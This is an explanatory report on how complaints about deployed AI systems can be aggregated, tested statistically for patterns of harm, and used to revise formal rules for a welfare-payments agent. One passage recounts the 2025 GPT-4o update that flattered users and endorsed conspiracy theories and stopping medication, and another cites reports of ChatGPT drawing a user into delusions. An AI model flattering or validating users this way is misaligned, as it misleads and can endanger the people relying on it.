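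Some developers already act on single reports. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how a project team handled more than 107 comments that users sent over about three months on Hyperscribe, an AI agent that works inside doctors' electronic records. The team linked each comment to an investigation record. Some comments led to a fix, such as a new instruction to distinguish past from current medication orders, while others described the system working as designed. Amending a verified specification takes much more work than changing an instruction, so a complaint about the notice rule should start a review without deciding its outcome.

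Severe harm can also justify action on a few reports. In November 2026 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after five reports that a clip on a child's car seat had broken into small pieces, which at least one child had put in their mouth. NHTSA also escalated an investigation of Tesla's driving software in poor visibility when it had nine crashes on file, one of them fatal. But it closed another investigation, of a Tesla feature for moving a car remotely, because incidents were rare and minor, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

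Finding a pattern is necessary when no single case shows that anything went wrong. A bank's refusal to give someone a mortgage may be reasonable, and only a comparison with other applicants can reveal discrimination. Similarly, one false discrepancy flag may be an ordinary error in matching records, but it suggests a systematic problem if most false flags fall on people whose names are spelled differently in two databases.

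The number of people a new rule would help also matters when the rule would have drawbacks. Delaying every suspension by a month might be worthwhile if it protected a hundred patients a quarter, but probably not if it protected two. One upheld complaint that the investigator has traced to an existing rule should be enough to get a dated decision from the drafters, but an amendment with significant drawbacks should usually need evidence of how many people it would help.

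### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a general design for learning about an AI system from complaints. It has three components:

- *Individual reporting*: people affected by a particular system report specific experiences with it.
- *Aggregation for evaluation*: an administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves.
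- *Evaluation-conditional action*: if the combined reports show certain problems, the administrator acts on them.

The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator. A developer can fix the system but may prefer to ignore the results. An outsider may want to act on the results but can't fix the system. Mozilla, for example, collected YouTube users' reports of bad video recommendations. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

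As far as the researchers know, no public mechanism of this kind is in mainstream use for AI. The well-known AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so people can learn little from them about how any one system behaves.

Two American databases show why it matters to analyze reports together. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted. By contrast, officials monitor the vaccine database VAERS for side effects that appear unusually often, and have discovered many that way. Like the Bureau's database, a grievance mechanism that only compensated people one by one could leave patterns across complaints unaddressed.

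On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. There was no formal grievance mechanism, but users complained online that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including conspiracy theories and decisions to stop taking medication. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began withdrawing the update, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). VentureBeat also reported that the withdrawal followed widespread complaints, in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

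OpenAI had plenty of feedback before the release, but it was misleading. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their reaction more weight than the concerns of the expert testers who thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably made the model more agreeable. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Unlike a rating of whether someone liked an answer, a written complaint can explain what was wrong with it.

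The case is less encouraging for harms that attract less attention. Flattery affected nearly everyone and was easy to show in funny screenshots. Around the same time, people described on Reddit how ChatGPT had drawn someone close to them into spiritual delusions over several weeks, and Dai, Raji and colleagues found no comparable public response from OpenAI. A harm such as an unopened letter about a welfare payment is even less likely to attract public attention.

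OpenAI's Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, so the complaints did not reveal a gap in the rules. OpenAI had to fix the model and add tests for flattery to its release process. Even a very clear pattern of complaints therefore does not establish whether the specification is at fault.

### A test for over-represented groups

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for patterns of harm. The test checks whether any group makes up a much larger share of the reports than of the people who deal with the system.

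Let $\mu_G^0$ be the share of group $G$ among those people, and $\mu_G$ its underlying share of reports. The administrator chooses a factor $\beta$ and tests

$$H_0: \mu_G \le \beta\mu_G^0 \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: \mu_G > \beta\mu_G^0.$$

With $\beta = 2$, a group that makes up 4 per cent of users has to account for more than 8 per cent of reports.

A group can be over-represented because the system harms it more often or because its members complain more readily. To separate these explanations, the researchers define the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of harms. Call it $\rho_G$ for the group and $\rho$ for everyone. By Bayes' rule,

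$$\frac{\mu_G}{\mu_G^0} = \frac{\Pr[\text{report} \mid G]}{\Pr[\text{report}]} = \frac{\rho_G}{\rho}\cdot RR_G,$$

where $RR_G$ is the relative risk, the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the left side is at least $\beta$, and the group over-reports by a factor of at most $b$, so that $\rho_G \le b\rho$, then

$$RR_G \ge \frac{\beta}{b}.$$

In the researchers' example, no group over-reports by more than 25 per cent, and the test finds a group that files at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports. That group's relative risk is then at least $1.75/1.25 = 1.4$, so its members are harmed at least 40 per cent more often than average.

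A company will want to check for patterns as complaints arrive. Repeating an ordinary significance test as data come in pushes the chance of a false alarm towards 100 per cent, as *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) explains. A sequential test avoids this by limiting the chance of *ever* wrongly flagging a group to a chosen level $\alpha$, however long the test runs.

In the simplest version, the administrator counts the reports from each group and flags the group if its count after $t$ reports exceeds

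$$\theta_t = t\beta\mu_G^0 + C\sqrt{2.07\,t\,\ln\!\left(|\mathcal{G}|\,\frac{(2+\log_2 t)^2}{\alpha}\right)},$$

where $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of groups. The first term is the count to expect from a group exactly at the limit. The second is a margin for chance, which allows for checking many groups after every report.

The *finite-sample* version sets the constant $C$ to $1/2$, and its guarantee holds for any number of reports. The *asymptotic* version sets $C = \sqrt{\beta\mu_G^0(1-\beta\mu_G^0)}$, which gives a smaller margin, but its guarantee holds only approximately, once there are many reports. The administrator should ignore any flags the asymptotic version raises in the first few dozen reports.

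A third version works like a series of bets against $H_0$. Each group has a score that starts at zero, and each report changes it by

$$\ln\left(1 + \lambda(\mathbf{1}[\text{report from } G] - \beta\mu_G^0)\right),$$

where the stake $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise. If $H_0$ is true, a gambler can't expect to make money from these bets, so a high score is evidence against it. The administrator flags the group when the score reaches $\ln(|\mathcal{G}|/\alpha)$. This *betting-style* version has the same strict guarantee as the finite-sample one. The researchers adjust the stake after each report to reach a flag sooner.

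### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai, Gradu and colleagues first tried the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set $\alpha$ at 0.1. At $\beta = 2$, the betting-style version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. Boys aged 12 to 15 were not yet eligible then, since regulators authorised vaccination for their age group only around 10 May.

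The researchers already knew to look for myocarditis as a side effect. Doctors had published case studies in early 2021 that could have suggested it, but someone would still have had to pick it out from all the other symptoms in the database.

The second trial used American mortgage applications from 2019. The researchers took about 183,000 people whom three large lenders had refused and divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. These people had no complaint channel, so the researchers simulated the complaints. The table shows how many reports each version needed. The mortgage figures are averages over 100 random orderings, and they assume that every refused applicant complained.

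| Version | Vaccine, men 18–29, $\beta = 2$ | Vaccine, boys 12–17, $\beta = 2$ | Mortgages, first flag, $\beta = 1.2$ | Mortgages, first flag, $\beta = 1.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 34 | 256 | 69 | 2,703 |
| Betting-style | 61 | 241 | 519 | 9,977 |
| Finite-sample | 69 | 530 | 1,546 | 29,751, with no flag within 40,000 reports in 24 of 100 runs |

The asymptotic version is usually the fastest, but it can be misleading. In one simulation, the applicants in the worst financial health complained most, although their refusals were the easiest to justify. At $\beta = 1.6$, the asymptotic version raised its first flag after 271 reports on average, and the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. The betting-style version took 1,688 reports but found groups with an average relative risk of 1.71. Both correctly found groups over-represented among the reports, which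 is all the test can guarantee.

Raising $\beta$ from 1.2 to 1.8 made the betting-style version about 19 times slower. The researchers suggest starting with a low $\beta$ and then testing higher values on the same reports, which is statistically valid.

### Sixty complaints out of four hundred

Suppose hospital patients are 4 per cent of welfare recipients but have sent 60 of the first 400 complaints (15 per cent) about the payments agent. At eleven a quarter, those 60 complaints would take about sixteen months to arrive. The company tests 20 groups with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 2$.

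A group exactly at the limit would have sent $400 \times 2 \times 0.04 = 32$ complaints. The square root in the formula is about 94.2. The finite-sample version adds half of that to 32, giving a threshold of about 79, and raises no flag. The asymptotic version multiplies the square root by $C \approx 0.27$ instead, giving a threshold of about 58, and does raise a flag.

If the patients' share stayed at 15 per cent, the asymptotic version would flag them after about 332 complaints and the finite-sample version after about 1,161. At the same pace, the first would take a little over a year and the second almost four years. About 124 more hospital patients would have complained between the two flags.

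A strict test therefore means that more patients lose payments before anyone looks for a pattern, while a lenient one means that analysts spend more time on false leads. If a flag only starts an inquiry, a false lead might take a few days to investigate, so the company should prefer the lenient test. A strict test would make more sense if a flag automatically changed the rule for everyone.

The company should not treat the absence of a flag as a sign that nothing is wrong. The margin in the finite-sample version suits a group that sends about half of all reports, but is far too wide for one that sends near 8 per cent. Even at $\beta = 1$ the threshold would be about 63 complaints, so this version could not confirm that hospital patients are over-represented at all, although chance would almost never produce 60 complaints when 16 are expected.

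The betting-style version largely avoids this problem. Suppose, for simplicity, that the company fixes the stake at 0.5 before the first complaint. Each complaint from a hospital patient then adds about 0.378 to the score, and every other complaint subtracts about 0.041. After 60 complaints from hospital patients and 340 others, the score is about 8.8. This is above the threshold of $\ln(20/0.05)$, or about 6.0, so the company gets both a flag and the strict guarantee.

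A company that chose its test after seeing the complaints could always choose one that raised no flag. The ministry should therefore set the version of the test, $\alpha$ and the starting value of $\beta$ in the contract.

### Unknown reporting rates

A flag shows that a group is over-represented among complaints. To conclude that the group faces a higher risk of harm, we also need a value for $b$, how readily its members report harm compared with other claimants, and this test can't supply one. If hospital patients over-report by at most 25 per cent, a flag at $\beta = 2$ means that their relative risk is at least 1.6. But if social workers on the wards help them complain, they might report twice as readily as other claimants. Then $b = 2$, and the same flag is compatible with an average risk. If patients are too ill to complain, the group may never reach the threshold, however badly the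 rule affects them.

Liu and colleagues' method for fallen trees doesn't help here, because it needs several people to report the same incident. The company could instead telephone a random sample of people whose payments the agent had suspended and ask whether they had been in hospital, whether they had received the notice and whether they had complained. Comparing the answers would give a rough estimate of $b$, though people who are hard to reach by post may not answer the phone either.

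The test also needs a reliable figure for the group's share of users, and often only the company has one. In December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints that Tesla's driving software had run red lights or broken other traffic rules. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla how many vehicles had the software and how many miles they had driven with it engaged, figures needed to judge whether 62 complaints was a high number.

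For the payments agent, the company has to decide whether to compare complainants with all recipients or only with those whose payments the agent suspends. If hospital patients are 4 per cent of recipients but 12 per cent of people with suspended payments, most of their over-representation among complainants comes from how often the agent suspends their payments. The drafters would then need to examine what triggers a flag as well as the notice rule.

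Auditors can also test the system's decisions directly. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes a sequential test of whether the gap between two groups' decision rates exceeds a set tolerance. Such an audit doesn't depend on who complains, but somebody has to choose which groups to compare. Before the first complaints, nobody had a reason to compare hospital patients with everyone else.

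### Small and unforeseen groups

If two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the test usually flags the larger one first. Suppose blind claimants, who can't read a printed notice, are 0.4 per cent of recipients and send 1.5 per cent of complaints. They are over-represented by the same factor as the hospital patients, but even the asymptotic version of the test would need about 3,800 complaints to flag them, which would take thirteen years at the example's pace.

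One answer is to group complaints by trace. Blind claimants, hospital patients and people who have just moved house may all have the same trace of a notice, no reply and a suspension. Dai, Gradu and colleagues point out that groups need not be demographic and could, for example, consist of people who received the same batch of a medicine. The company can also count the people in such a group using its own log. But the group would include people who read the notice and ignored it, which weakens the pattern. For very small groups, it is better to rely on the single trace that shows the gap.

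The test also covers only the groups on the administrator's list. Analysts may add a group, such as hospital patients, because several of its members have complained, but the test for that group should count only complaints made after it was added, since the earlier ones were the reason for adding it.

Software that sorts text by topic can suggest ways to group complaints. Dai, Huang and colleagues used it in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) to sort 467 comments from doctors about an AI tool that writes up medical appointments. The largest safety topic was medication errors, with 72 comments. Another 67 comments were about sleep medicine, but these seemed to reflect one specialist who complained a lot. Only 55 of the 470 doctors had commented, and one had sent 151 comments. Analysts should therefore count how many people raised each topic as well as how many complaints it received.

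Social media is another source of ideas. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) tracked what users of that Reddit forum wrote about over time. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship increased substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Dai, Raji and colleagues note that analysts could have spotted the increase almost as it happened. The posts can't show how common such use is.

### Campaigns and floods

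People can manipulate complaint statistics in either direction. In the payments example, 23 invented complaints attributed to hospital patients would be enough to raise a flag even in the finite-sample version. Hiding the pattern would take fewer changes. If three of the 60 real complaints were missing, perhaps because the company had filed them under another heading, the asymptotic version would no longer raise a flag. Adding 22 unrelated complaints to the first 400 would have the same effect.

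Dai, Raji and colleagues take this risk seriously and compare it to review bombing, in which crowds coordinate to post bad reviews. They leave open how well a reporting system could withstand it, since no such system exists to study.

A grievance mechanism is better protected against false complaints than a review site is against false reviews. Since staff check complaints against the log, a fraudster would need real case numbers, or real claimants willing to lie about being in hospital. Random checks would catch most attempts at fraud. If 23 of 83 hospital complaints were false and investigators checked ten at random, they would pick at least one false complaint about 97 per cent of the time. An outside body should also check a sample of the complaints filed under other headings, in case the company is hiding complaints there.

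An honest campaign is harder to deal with. A charity might visit hospital wards and help 23 patients complain about suspensions that really happened. This raises $b$ and changes the count as much as fraud would, but every complaint deserves an investigation and, if justified, a remedy. Analysts could ask complainants how they heard about the channel and check whether the pattern remains without the charity's cases. If it disappears, the statistical evidence is weaker, but each trace still shows that the rule has a gap.

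AI makes it easy to file complaints in large numbers. Suppose AI assistants file 1,000 complaints about real suspensions for claimants who were not in hospital. Hospital patients' share then falls to 60 of 1,400 complaints, or 4.3 per cent, and the pattern disappears although nobody has lied. Counting only one complaint per suspension would not fix this, because each of the new complaints is about a different suspension.

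A better solution is to compare each group's upheld complaints per thousand suspensions. That rate doesn't fall for hospital patients when other people complain more. If there are too many complaints to investigate fully, investigators can estimate the rate from a random sample of each group's complaints, as long as everyone eventually gets an answer. A flood of complaints could even make the statistics more accurate. If software offered to complain for everyone who lost a payment, differences in who complains would matter much less.

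### After a flag

When the test flags hospital patients, analysts should search the log for similar traces, including those of people who never complained, and check that the cases have the same cause. The drafters then need the traces and an estimate of how many people the rule affects.

After an amendment, complaints should be counted afresh from the day it takes effect, so that old complaints don't obscure new ones. By 17 November 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo had updated the software in all its affected vehicles to keep them from passing school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. But most of the incidents identified in NHTSA's investigation happened after that date, and in November 2026 the agency opened a review of whether the fix was adequate.

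## Drafting the amendment in formal terms

Once the drafters have the traces behind the upheld complaints, they must write a rule that would have prevented those harms but still lets the ministry suspend payments for good reason. Computer scientists who study rules for software agents have worked on a very similar problem, though mostly with simulated cars.

### From upheld complaints to labelled traces

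*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that revises traffic rules using records of how vehicles behaved. An evaluator outside the program labels each vehicle's trace as positive or negative. The program then looks for a rule that vehicles broke in the negative traces and obeyed in the positive ones, without access to the reasons for the labels. In a highway simulation, a trace was positive if the vehicle covered ten kilometres in under 450 seconds and its CO2 emissions stayed below a limit. The rules could refer only to things like speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead, not to emissions or travel time. Even so, the revised rules were significantly better than the original ones at distinguishing positive traces from negative ones.

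This division of labour suits a grievance mechanism, because claimants shouldn't have to phrase their complaints in terms of flags and notices. The investigator acts as the evaluator, and each upheld complaint they attribute to the specification supplies a harmful trace. Complaints with other causes, such as the jammed printer, should stay out of the data, since a new rule wouldn't fix them.

Acceptable traces are harder to get, but the drafters need them too, because a rule that forbade every suspension would be consistent with any number of harmful traces. They can't assume that a suspension was harmless just because nobody complained about it. Better sources are complaints that an investigator rejected after reviewing the evidence, suspensions that a tribunal upheld, and a random sample of cases in which someone has phoned the claimant. The program treats the labels as correct, so any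 mistake in them can end up in the rule.

### Conditional norms

The notice rule is a *conditional norm*, a formal rule that forbids or requires something from the moment a condition holds until a release event occurs. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, give an exact definition. A conditional prohibition has three parts: a condition $C$, a forbidden state $P$ and a release event $D$ (which they call a deadline). A trace $(s_1, \ldots, s_m)$ violates it if there are positions $i \le j$ such that

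$$C \text{ holds at } s_i, \quad P \text{ holds at } s_j, \quad \text{and } D \text{ holds at no } s_k \text{ with } i < k < j.$$

A trace violates the rule if the forbidden state follows the condition with no release event strictly between them. In this notation, the payments agent's rule is (flag, suspend, notice). The patient's trace, (flag, notice, suspend), doesn't violate it because the notice comes between the flag and the suspension.

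### Changing the rule as little as possible

*Minimal revision* means finding the rule that differs least from the existing one while still classifying all the labelled traces correctly. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest it for rules that people already accept. It also makes sense for a verified system, where engineers may be able to reuse more of the old proof after a small change. One way to measure the difference is to count edits, each of which adds or removes one alternative in one of the rule's three parts.

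The 2021 paper proves that minimal revision is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed rule fits the traces, but no known method always finds a fitting rule quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof translates 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into traces. The task in 3SAT is to set variables to true or false so that every requirement in a list holds. Each variable becomes a pair of states, and choosing which of the two counts as a release event sets the variable.

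A rule of this kind consists of three sets of states: those that start the prohibition, those it forbids and those that end it. With $n$ states there are $8^n$ possible rules. The four events in the payments example give 4,096 rules, which a laptop could try almost instantly, but 20 states give more than a billion billion.

Drafters can still get useful results on small problems. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that repairs rules written in linear temporal logic, a common language for stating how events may follow one another. In one example, a robot arm had to reach a green region and avoid a red one, and its designer later wanted it to visit a blue region as well. From good and bad demonstrations, the tool kept the old specification and added the missing requirement. It solved all 20 test problems of this type,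 in 37 seconds on average, but these problems had only three basic terms and at most 16 example traces. When relaxing rules that were too strict, it solved 53 of 78 problems within three minutes.

For larger problems, the 2022 program builds only a limited number of candidate rules, which keeps it fast but means it may miss a better rule. The notice rule is small enough that computing time isn't the difficulty.

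### Two drafts that fit the same complaints

Suppose the drafters have three labelled traces:

- (flag, notice, suspend) is harmful. It is the hospital patient's trace.
- (flag, suspend) is also harmful. It dates from a day when an unverified update to the gate let a suspension through without a notice. The old rule already forbids it, and the new one should too.
- (flag, notice, reply, suspend) is acceptable. The claimant answered the letter and confirmed the discrepancy.

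No single edit fits all three cases. For example, if the drafters remove "notice" as the release event, the rule never stops applying and also forbids the acceptable trace. If they add "reply" as another release event, the notice still releases the rule and the patient still loses the payment. If they add "notice" to the condition, the patient keeps the payment, but the agent can't suspend the other claimant's payment even after the reply.

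Either of two drafts is enough. The *replacement draft* replaces "notice" with "reply" as the release event, giving (flag, suspend, reply). The *extension draft* adds "notice" to the condition and "reply" to the release events, giving (flag or notice, suspend, notice or reply). Under the extension draft, a notice ends the prohibition that the flag started but immediately starts a new one, which lasts until the claimant replies.

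The extension draft works only because a release event counts only if it comes *strictly* between the condition and the forbidden state. The 2022 paper's definition of violation also counts a release event at either end. Under that definition, the notice would cancel the prohibition it had just started, and the patient would again lose the payment. Drafters and engineers therefore have to agree on the definition before they discuss the rule.

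The table compares the drafts with the old rule. The last column shows a third option, which keeps the old rule and adds a separate one.

| Trace | Finding | Old rule | Replacement draft | Extension draft | Old rule plus (notice, suspend, reply) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flag, suspend | Harmful | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| flag, notice, suspend | Harmful | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
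| flag, notice, reply, suspend | Acceptable | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| notice, suspend | None | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| flag, reply, suspend | None | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

The two drafts differ on (notice, suspend), a suspension that follows a notice without any flag. This could happen when a claimant reports a new job and the agent sends a letter confirming that the payment will stop. Waiting for a reply to that letter would be pointless and might leave the claimant with money to pay back. It could also happen when the agent writes to everyone for an annual review and stops paying those who don't answer, including people in hospital. Nobody has complained about either case, so the complaints don't show which draft is better.

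Of the 4,096 possible rules, 12 fit the three traces, and each behaves exactly like one of the two drafts. The evidence from the three complaints narrows the choice to these two drafts, but choosing between them requires other information.

Zhang and colleagues warn that traces usually specify only part of what people want. In their example, a robot has one good trace, in which it goes from region A to region B, and one bad trace, in which it enters a dangerous region and never leaves. A program could infer that the robot must start in A and then stay in B forever. That rule fits both traces, but the developer only wanted to keep the robot from getting stuck in the dangerous region.

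When two drafts give different results for the same trace, the drafters can turn that trace into a useful question for claimants' groups. They can describe the annual review and ask whether the agent should have to wait for a reply. People can answer without reading any logic, but someone with the authority to adopt the amendment still has to choose between the drafts.

### What both drafts give away

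The last row of the table is more worrying. The old rule forbids (flag, reply, suspend) because there has been no notice. Both drafts allow it, so a revision meant to protect claimants who can't read their post would remove a protection from other claimants. For example, if a claimant sends a late answer to last year's letter and the log records it as a reply, the agent could stop the payment without ever having told the claimant about the new discrepancy.

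More edits wouldn't help. The reply must be what makes the acceptable trace acceptable, since the patient's trace also contains a notice. Any single rule of this form that fits the three traces will therefore accept a reply as a release event, whether or not a notice came first.

Keeping the old rule and adding (notice, suspend, reply) solves the problem. After a flag, the agent can then suspend only once there has been a notice and, after it, a reply. This also works under either definition of violation.

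A program that minimises edits would not have suggested this. If it revises one rule at a time, it cannot add another. If it can add rules, a new one takes three additions, while each of the drafts takes only two edits. The number of edits reflects how much the text changes, but it is a poor guide to how much people's protection changes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can minimise only changes in a formula's structure, while another research group's method can minimise the set of behaviours that a formula allows.

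Like a rule that requires confirmed receipt, the added rule could leave people in debt if they never answer letters. It would also restart the prohibition if a reminder were sent after the reply. The drafters could accept a caseworker's visit as another release event, but no program would generate that option from these traces because none contains a visit.

### Rights floors

Some rules should be harder to weaken than others. A *rights floor* is a part of the specification, derived from human rights, that the ordinary amendment process may not weaken. The old notice rule is a plausible candidate, since it stops the agent from cutting off someone's income without warning.

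Deciding what belongs in the floor takes human judgement, but deciding whether an amendment weakens it can be a matter of logic. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, compare sets of rules by the behaviour they forbid. Let $\text{Viol}(N)$ be the set of traces that violate at least one rule in the set $N$. Replacing $N$ with $N'$ is a *strengthening* if

$$\text{Viol}(N') \supset \text{Viol}(N),$$

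so that the new rules forbid everything the old ones did and something more. It is a *relaxation* if the new rules forbid only part of what the old ones did. Anything else is an *alteration*. Both two-edit drafts are alterations, because they forbid the patient's trace but allow (flag, reply, suspend). Someone who looked only at the complaints would probably take them for strengthenings.

An amended specification $N'$ respects the rights floor $F$ as long as $\text{Viol}(N') \supseteq \text{Viol}(F)$. Both drafts fail this test if the old notice rule is in the floor. Adding a rule always passes, since any trace that violates the old rules still violates them after the addition. In practice, this means writing the floor as separate rules and answering complaints by adding rules, without changing the floor's text.

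If rules are only ever added, they will eventually get in the way, so it is sometimes right to relax one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a radiation therapy machine that needs a metal spreader in front of its powerful X-ray beam. A rule requiring the spreader whenever the machine is in X-ray mode can stop it from switching modes at all. The rule only needs to require the spreader when the machine is in X-ray mode and the beam fires. Relaxing a rights floor in a similar way might be sensible, but the company shouldn't be able to do it through the ordinary process.

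A company could also weaken the floor without changing its text. For example, engineers could decide that a message in an app the claimant has never opened counts as a "notice", and the rule would then protect fewer people. The floor therefore has to include the definitions of its terms.

Tools that repair specifications can have a similar safeguard. *AuXSpec* (2026), a system in which language models write formal specifications of programs, instructs the model that repairs faulty specifications to change as little as possible. If the only repair that compiles would weaken the meaning, the model must return the text unchanged and report that it found no faithful repair. The instructions also name changes that look technical but count as weakening, such as restricting a statement to a range of cases that the original problem doesn't mention. The model may not follow these instructions, so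 a company should still run the logical test on its rights floor.

### When the log has no word for the problem

The trace (flag, notice, suspend), which the example has treated as harmful, also occurs when claimants read the notice, ignore it and lose a payment they weren't entitled to. No rule can forbid the hospital patient's suspension and allow theirs, because the log records only flags, notices, replies and suspensions, not whether a claimant was in hospital.

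A program that picks the rule with the fewest misclassified traces will favour the larger group. Suppose eleven hospital patients and 300 people who ignored the letter produce the same trace. Allowing the trace gets eleven cases wrong and forbidding it gets 300 wrong, so the program allows it and leaves the patients unprotected.

The 2022 paper illustrates the same preference with six good traces and six bad ones. One rule misjudges one good trace and lets two bad ones through, so it is right 75 per cent of the time. Another stops all six bad traces but also blocks four good ones, so it is right 67 per cent of the time. The program would choose the first rule. Dell'Anna and colleagues say that users can replace accuracy with another measure when some errors are worse than others. Users should do so for welfare payments, because a wrongful suspension can make a claimant lose their home, while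 a needless delay costs the ministry some money.

It would be better for the log to record "admitted" and "discharged". The patient's trace would then become (admitted, flag, notice, suspend), and the drafters could add the rule (admitted, suspend, discharged). This would protect hospital patients without changing the outcome for people who ignored the letter. But the agent could still stop the payment on the day the patient came home, before they had opened their post. A further rule, (discharged, suspend, notice), would require a new notice first.

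The program can't invent these words, but the patient's complaint mentions the hospital stay. Complaints therefore give drafters more than labels. An analyst who kept only the trace from each complaint would lose the text that explains why two identical traces had different outcomes.

A rule about admissions would require hospitals to share sensitive information with the ministry, and somebody would have to keep that information accurate. It would also do nothing for blind claimants or people who have just moved house. A rule that requires a reply would help them, but the drafters have to choose between a broad rule that delays many justified suspensions and a narrow one that helps only the people they thought of.

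Sometimes the form of the rule limits what an amendment can express. Dell'Anna and colleagues show that no conditional norm can separate the traces $(s_1, s_2, s_3)$ and $(s_1, s_1, s_2, s_3)$, which differ only in a repeated state. For the same reason, the drafters couldn't write a conditional norm that allows a suspension after two notices but forbids it after one. They would have to record the second notice as a different event, such as "reminder", or use a richer logic.

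### Translating plain language into logic

Claimants, caseworkers and lawyers will mostly discuss an amendment in ordinary sentences, which somebody then has to translate into a formula. Language models can do much of this translation. They rarely make grammatical mistakes in the formal language, but they often get the meaning wrong.

The size of the problem varies a lot between studies. In the planning benchmark that Dantas and colleagues report, GPT-4o wrote valid code 96.1 per cent of the time, but most translations in the benchmark had the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a purpose-built translator into temporal logic, produced well-formed formulas 93.7 per cent of the time, but only 27.8 per cent of its output matched the intended meaning. That was still better than the general-purpose models in the comparison, which date from 2024.

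Newer models do much better. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models each translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times per requirement. The researchers counted syntax errors in only two of the 450 formulas. GPT 5.2 was right on the first attempt 83 per cent of the time, and the weakest model, GPT 5-mini, 63 per cent. The test was small and the researchers judged the formulas by hand, so the results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The models are about a year old, and current ones would probably score higher.

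The mistakes in that test matter more for the payments agent than the averages do. The models did worst on a requirement that allowed manual override except under two conditions, which they translated correctly on the first attempt only 17 per cent of the time. A typical wrong formula permitted override when neither condition held, which looks reasonable, but didn't forbid it when one did. An amendment could take the same form: "The agent may suspend a payment after a reply, except while the claimant is in hospital." Translated the same way, it would not protect claimants in hospital, and a verifier would prove that the agent obeys it even if the agent suspended their payments.

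Some sentences have no single correct translation. "Wait until 28 days after a notice and a phone call" could mean 28 days after both, or 28 days after the notice with a call at any time. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT could list all the readings of five ambiguous sentences. ChatGPT listed them all for three sentences and found none of the correct readings for one. Its main error was attaching a time condition in the wrong place. A better model might list every reading, but somebody would still have to say which one the ministry meant.

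Agreeing on the vocabulary beforehand probably helps. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend trying this because many errors came from badly chosen basic terms, such as terms that combined several events. *PolicyKG* (2026), which translates institutions' written policies into machine-checkable constraints, offers some support. At first, 49.6 per cent of its rules matched the agreed vocabulary exactly, and after a program standardised the terms, 86.6 per cent did. A matching term can still be the wrong one, but two rules about notices will at least refer to the same event.

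Translating the formula back into English can catch many of the remaining errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) tested this on 714 sentences about who may use which data. A model filled in a fixed template, and ordinary software used it to build the formal rule, which was faithful to the original sentence 95.7 per cent of the time. The system then translated each rule into English, and a model checked whether it meant the same as the original sentence. This check sent about one sentence in ten to a person for review and found 26 of the 31 errors. In the researchers' earlier work, checking that rules were well formed caught only 9.2 per cent of deliberately planted errors. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) is stricter and withholds any formula whose English version scores too low against the original.

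Access rules are simpler than rules about the order of events, so the payments company shouldn't count on 95.7 per cent. A correct translation can also lose its meaning later. The software that Habib and colleagues used to enforce their rules can't express conditions such as "after registration closes", so the exported file keeps them only as comments. The researchers also tested a cautious version that denies anything that is allowed only under a condition. For welfare payments, the cautious choice would be to forbid the suspension whenever the software can't check the condition.

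The payments company can also check the new formula without a language model by running it on the labelled traces. If the formula allows the hospital patient's trace, the translation is wrong, even if its English version sounds right. The drafters can also test the formula on traces they make up, such as one where a claimant goes into hospital the day after replying. These tests won't catch an error that doesn't affect any of the traces, so the company should add the trace from each new upheld complaint to the set and keep it there for later amendments.

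## Checking the amended specification before it takes effect

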